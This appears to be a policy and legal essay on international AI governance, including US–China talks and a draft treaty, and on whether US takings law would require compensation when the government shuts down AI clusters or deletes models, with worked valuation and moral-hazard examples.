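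Critics also fear that such a system would give governments dangerous powers over research and computing. Its proponents accept the risk but argue that racing ahead is worse, since a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting as safeguards. Their argument depends heavily on superintelligence arriving soon. People who doubt that have less reason to accept decades of supervision, and some who expect it think a short pause would be enough.

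Finally, neither of the two governments whose consent the plan needs has agreed to it. Its drafters acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will did not exist. They proposed starting with joint declarations and hotlines, then sharing information about data centres, and only later introducing limits and inspections. They argue that having a text ready would help if leaders became frightened.

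### The US–China dialogue

American officials had tried to discuss AI systems that escape control with a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, but the delegation treated the subject as theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

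Mythos revived the talks. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry). In September, in Washington, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

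Describing the programme on 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the remarks it quoted, he mentioned neither inspections nor limits on computing power.

Even the warning channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

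Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported the same day that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

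Chips remain the main grievance between the United States and China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to their truce. MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow chip sales between members, so China could gain easier access to American chips in return for letting inspectors monitor them. The United States would have to give up its most effective means of holding China back, and China would have to admit American inspectors to its largest data centres.

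## When owners must be paid: US takings law and the price of an AI cluster

A treaty might require the United States to scrap AI chips, but it would not settle whether the government owed the owners compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. An owner seeking compensation must first persuade a court that the government's action was a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down a family's cedar trees without paying for them.

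### The cedars and the orchards

Cedar rust is a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees. It hardly harms the cedars but damages the apples' leaves and fruit, and it cannot spread directly from one apple tree to another. Growers at the time could protect an orchard only by removing nearby cedars. A Virginia law of 1914 declared cedars near orchards a public nuisance. If ten local landowners asked for an inspection, the state entomologist could order any cedar within two miles of a threatened orchard to be cut down.

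Casper Miller, his mother and his sister had about 200 cedars along the drive to their house. They estimated the damage to their property at $5,000 to $7,000, two or three years' income for an average American family. A county court allowed them $100 for the cost of removal and let them keep the wood. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to cut down the trees. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and that doing nothing while rust spread to the apple trees would have been "none the less a choice". The state could save whichever property was worth more to the public.

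Miller v. Schoene would help a government that wanted to close AI clusters without paying, because the cedars were harmful only to the apple trees nearby, much as a cluster is an ordinary computing centre until somebody trains a dangerous model on it. The state entomologist could also condemn every cedar within range of an orchard, including those with no sign of rust.

But the judges accepted that felling was the only practicable way to protect the apples, and the Millers could contest the order in court before anyone touched a tree. Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, contrasts this with an 1891 Massachusetts case in which officials killed a horse they wrongly believed had a contagious disease. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in that state, ruled that the officials had to compensate the owner, who had had no chance to prove the horse was healthy. Holmes later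 joined the US Supreme Court's decision against the Millers, and Fischel infers that the chance to object made the difference. On that reading, an order to delete a model within hours looks more like the horse case, because the owner would have little time to contest it.

### When a restriction goes too far

Most retirement orders would stop an owner from using property, but the state would not acquire it. The Supreme Court accepted in 1922 that such a restriction can be a taking if it goes "too far", and in *Penn Central* (1978) it set out the factors for deciding when one does. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, build an office tower above the station. The Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, the interference with the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It ruled against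 the owner, finding that the company could still run the station at a reasonable return and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites.

A stricter rule applies when regulation makes land worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two plots on a South Carolina island, intending to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there to protect its beaches. A trial judge found that the ban had made the plots worthless and awarded him $1.23 million. In *Lucas* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state must pay in such a case unless its existing property or nuisance law prohibited what the owner wanted to do. Declaring the use harmful does not exempt the state, because legislatures could then avoid paying almost every time.

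This rule would do little to protect owners of chips or weights. In the majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished land from personal property, meaning movable possessions. He reasoned that because governments have long regulated commerce closely, owners should know that a new rule may make their goods worthless.

Under *Lucas*, new knowledge can make a previously acceptable use a nuisance, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach would strengthen the state's case. The U.S. Supreme Court also said that if other owners in the same position may continue a use, that is a sign the use is lawful. A state that closed one company's cluster but let a rival run an identical one would struggle on this point. Officials defending the order against Fable 5 would have the same problem if Anthropic was right that competing models could find the same software flaws.

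Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result in *Lucas* but thought nuisance law too narrow a basis for regulation in a complex society. He would have asked whether the ban defeated the owner's reasonable expectations, though he conceded that this test is partly circular, since owners expect whatever courts allow. The circularity could help a government that fears AI, because each hearing or bill about dangerous models makes it harder for a developer to claim later that it did not expect a shutdown. Kennedy's answer was that expectations must rest on objective rules and customs, which do not include a senator's speech.

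### Raisins, pesticides and secrets

The law is much clearer when the government wants the property for itself. The leading case on movable goods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne et al. v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices stable, federal rules required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop for free, 47% of it in one season. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and another $200,000 for disobeying. The Court ruled that the government must pay when it seizes movable property, just as when it seizes a house. The Court accepted that a ban on selling the raisins might have cost the family just as much without being a taking.

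The government could not confiscate a company's chips for a national laboratory without paying for them. In its ruling on the nuclear closures, Germany's constitutional court held that an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property, but American judges can find a taking even when the state gains nothing. Holmes, for example, wrote that the dead horse was "taken for public use", although nobody could use it.

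The case that bears most directly on model weights is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it had to submit before it could sell them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to use the data when judging competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The judges ruled that trade secrets are property, even though nobody can touch them. Whether Monsanto could claim for a taking then depended on what the law had promised when it handed the data over:

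| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure allowed by statute | No |

Secret weights fit that case's definition of a trade secret well, since they are a compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. The protection ends when the owner publishes the secret, so a developer of open-weight models could not base a claim on secrecy, although it might still own the copies on its own machines.

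Monsanto's experience suggests that Congress can limit what the government owes by legislating early. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a company that trained a model afterwards would know that officials could suspend it. But an explicit promise creates a claim. If the government guaranteed that a model it had tested could stay on the market and then broke that guarantee, the developer would be in the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978. The favorable test results that Anthropic says it received before releasing Fable 5 are much weaker than such a guarantee.

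In *Horne*, the government cited *Monsanto* and argued that growers gave up raisins in exchange for access to the market. The Supreme Court replied that a licence to sell dangerous chemicals is a benefit for which the government may ask for something in return, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". Developers of advanced models would want to be treated like raisin growers. Their argument is stronger today than it would be if the federal government licensed models, because licensing would make them look like pesticide makers.

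### Who could claim

Suspending a model can be a taking even if the suspension ends, because the Constitution protects owners against temporary takings as well as permanent ones. Anthropic lost all income from Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and could have argued that no developer had reason to expect export law to reach a chatbot. But it kept the weights, went on selling its other models and had Fable 5 back within three weeks. Under the *Penn Central* test, its position looks like that of the railway company in that case, which was barred from building a tower above its station but could still use the station, and lost. An owner would have a better claim against a suspension with no end date, since a model that stays offline for a year may no longer have buyers when it returns.

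A takings claim also assumes that the government had the power to act. A company that thinks an order is unlawful would normally ask a judge to cancel it.

It is harder to predict whether the state would have to pay for deleting a model. The owner would argue that the state had taken a valuable trade secret by destroying it, even though nobody in government gained a copy. The state would cite the cedar case and an 1887 decision that let Kansas ruin a brewery without payment when it banned alcohol. A court might also consider that the developer could train the model again, which would reduce its loss. A developer would have the best chance of payment if its model was lawful when trained and it had no hearing before the deletion. The companies that the Federal Trade Commission ordered to delete models would have had a poor chance, because the agency alleged that they had no right to the data.

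The argument changes if officials keep the model. An independent custodian who stores an encrypted copy until the appeals are over is preserving evidence, but if an intelligence agency runs the copy to find software flaws, it is using the company's property, and the government would probably have to pay under *Horne*.

For a scrapped cluster, the owner's best argument is that the state had less destructive options. In *Miller v. Schoene*, Virginia had no other practicable way to save its apples than to have the Millers' cedars cut down, but inspectors can remove a cluster's fast cables or monitor what it runs. The Millers also kept their timber, while scrapping a cluster destroys chips that could do harmless work elsewhere. The state would reply that a buyer could reassemble the cluster somewhere else if the chips survived, which no one could do with a felled cedar.

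The land and buildings would raise less difficulty. *Lucas* protects land that has lost all its value, and a closed data centre still has a site and a power connection that another business could use.

### What Congress did about banned pesticides

Congress can pay owners even when the Constitution does not require it to, and it did so for pesticides. Under the 1972 law that contained the promises to Monsanto, if the EPA suspended a pesticide's registration to prevent an imminent hazard and then cancelled it, people left with unusable stock could recover their losses from the government. Both farmers and manufacturers qualified, except manufacturers who had known of facts that made the product unfit for registration and kept making it without telling the agency.

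Congress narrowed the pesticide payment scheme in 1988. Since then, only end users, such as farmers, have had a general right to payment. Manufacturers and dealers get federal money only if Congress specifically approves it. A dealer can recover the purchase price from its supplier, unless the supplier gave written notice at the time of sale that it would not give refunds.

Under the old rule, banning a dangerous product could leave the EPA with a bill that competed with its other work for money. The rule also shielded the companies that knew most about the chemicals from the cost of a ban. The new rule protects farmers, who have little means of testing a pesticide, and leaves manufacturers to bear the risk or pass it on in their prices.

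The same division would suit AI models quite well. A small company that had built its product around a withdrawn model could recover prepaid fees and perhaps some of the cost of switching, while the developer absorbed its own loss. Legion LegalTech, which sued over Fable 5, was in roughly the farmer's position. But a farmer can measure the loss by counting unused drums, whereas a software company mostly loses time and customers, and an indemnity limited to the purchase price would cover little of that.

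### Pricing 100,000 chips

Suppose the government closes a two-year-old cluster of 100,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, or $4 billion in all. The assumed price is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips implies about $31,000 each in 2025, and newer chips cost more. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's proportions, land, buildings and power supply would add about $2 billion, which the owner could partly recover by selling the site.

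The chips have at least four defensible values:

| Measure | Value | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $4.0 billion | 100,000 × $40,000 |
| Book value | $2.4 billion | Equal write-downs over five years, with three years left |
| Future earnings | $2.8 billion | $1.5 billion, $1.1 billion and $0.7 billion over three years, discounted at 10% a year |
| Resale value | $1.6 billion | $16,000 a chip, if a new $40,000 chip does 2.5 times the work |

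Book value depends on how long the owner's accountants assume the chips will last. If they assume six years instead of five, the same machines have a book value of $2.67 billion. Investors use the figure to see how the company spreads its costs, and a buyer has no reason to pay it.

The resale estimate starts from the price of a new chip. If a new chip costs $40,000 and does 2.5 times the work, an old one should sell for at most $16,000, and its higher electricity use per calculation would lower that price. Selling 100,000 at once would lower it further. The S19 mining machine lost a quarter of its value in eight days during China's bitcoin ban, and a similar fall would reduce the cluster's resale value to $1.2 billion. If buyers could not get new chips at all, the price could instead rise well above $16,000.

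The earnings in the table are illustrative. They fall each year because customers pay less for older chips, and the 10% discount accounts for money being worth less next year than today. An owner could make the total much larger by forecasting a boom.

American courts would probably choose a figure near the resale value. The judges in *Horne* used the market value at the time of the taking, and courts generally do not add the profits an owner hoped to make with the property. The owner could not claim earnings on top of the chips' value, because the market price already reflects what the chips can earn. If the state took the whole data centre, with its contracts and customers, the market value would be closer to $2.8 billion, because a buyer of a working business pays for its expected income.

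An owner who loses $2.8 billion of future earnings but can sell the chips for $1.6 billion is $1.2 billion worse off, but if the state has the chips scrapped, the loss is the full $2.8 billion. The state would have to think that keeping the chips out of a new cluster is worth the extra $1.6 billion, or find buyers it trusts.

Closing a large cluster also makes the remaining ones more valuable, including any that the same company owns. In *Horne*, Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues thought the government might deduct a similar benefit from the payment, because withholding some raisins raised the price of the rest. The majority rejected that deduction. But it cited a 1943 decision in which the judges ignored an increase in land prices caused by speculation about what the government would have to pay. Under that rule, an owner could not claim more because investors had bid up the price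 of clusters in the hope of a buyout.

Some or all of the payment might go to a lender instead of the AI company. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto* that it had already treated liens, a lender's rights over a borrower's property, as property that the Constitution protects. A bank that had lent against the chips could therefore expect a share. Customers would find it harder to get compensation, because American courts usually refuse to award it for a contract that fails only because the government acted against the other party.

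### Why a refund can encourage the wrong clusters

Fischel credits Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) with the first formal economic model of moral hazard in compensation. They worried that a landowner who expected payment might neglect a hazard, or even cultivate it to increase the award.

Suppose a cluster costs 100 to build, returns 115 if it runs, and returns nothing if the state closes it, which has a 20% chance of happening. The expected return is 80% of 115, or 92, so the owner would lose money on average and should not build. If the state promises to refund the cost of any cluster it closes, the owner has an 80% chance of getting 115 and a 20% chance of getting 100. That averages 112, so building looks profitable.

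On average, the owner gains 12 and taxpayers pay 20, so the country as a whole is 8 worse off, not counting any harm the cluster does while it runs.

The problem gets worse as the cluster gets more dangerous, because a full refund removes almost any reason to care about closure:

| Chance of closure | Expected return without payment | Expected return with a full refund |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103.5 | 113.5 |
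| 20% | 92 | 112 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 107.5 |
| 90% | 11.5 | 101.5 |

Even an owner who is nearly certain that the state will close the cluster would build it.

Virginia had a milder version of this trouble with its cedars. The Supreme Court's opinion suggests that owners had no right to damages, but Fischel found that the 1914 law, which Casper Miller had voted for as a state legislator, promised damages funded by a special tax on apple orchards. Most cedars grew wild and were worth more as fence posts than standing, yet owners began to wait for the growers to arrive so that they could claim damages. After a neighbour collected $25 for trees of no particular value, one farmer regretted having let his own go for nothing. In 1922 the growers' society resolved to oppose damages, and in 1926 Virginia's highest court read the law narrowly enough to exclude the value of the trees.

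Nebraska went further. It first compensated cedar owners in full, but within two years it paid them nothing, even for the cutting. Fischel concludes that partial payment was right, because sorting sincere claims from opportunistic ones would have cost more than most trees were worth. Valuing a few large AI clusters would cost little by comparison, so that part of his argument applies poorly to them.

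### Paying without encouraging recklessness

The cluster example assumes that the state closes only clusters that deserve it. If officials act from spite or by mistake, the 20% chance of closure reflects their unreliability, and an owner who decides not to build gives up a useful cluster. Having to pay would also make officials think harder before closing a site. The sensible compromise is to compensate owners fully when a court finds that the hazard did not exist, as Holmes did for the horse, and to pay them less or nothing when the hazard was real.

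Partial payment reduces the incentive to build clusters with too high a risk of closure, but does not remove it. In the example, a refund of 40 brings the owner's expected return to 100, so any smaller refund would stop that cluster from going ahead. But a refund of 40 would still make it profitable to build clusters with a closure risk between about 13% and 20% that nobody would otherwise build. Partial payment also slows compliance if the owner needs the money to carry out the order. Underfunded American telephone companies, for example, put off removing Huawei equipment.

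Insurance deals with the incentive more neatly. If the chance of closure is 20%, the fair premium for a refund of 100 is 20. Paying it lowers the owner's expected return from 112 back to 92, so the cluster remains a bad investment, but a closure would not ruin an owner who goes ahead anyway. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the site and offer a discount for better safeguards. However, insurers have almost no history of AI cluster closures from which to calculate a premium, and they know far less about a developer's models than the developer does. Some would refuse cover, and others would exclude government orders.

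Another approach is to make the industry pay. In 2003 the United States bought out 91 vessels from the Pacific coast trawl fleet that caught groundfish, such as sole and cod-like species, because the fleet was too large for the fish available. The buyout cost about $46 million. Congress contributed $10 million, and the rest was a federal loan that the remaining boats have to repay through a fee on their catch. Their owners could afford the fee because they had fewer competitors.

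AI companies that kept their clusters would benefit in the same way, since a closed site's customers would need another provider. A flat fee would be unfair, both because careful companies would subsidise reckless ones and because the moral hazard would move from the taxpayer to the industry. A fee that rose with each cluster's risk would work more like insurance, if someone could measure that risk.

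Companies that pay for closures would want to choose which of their rivals to close. Virginia's growers drafted the cedar law and paid for the cutting, but the state entomologist decided which trees to cut, and owners could appeal the decision in court. If a levy on AI companies funded closures, a regulator would likewise need to choose the clusters.
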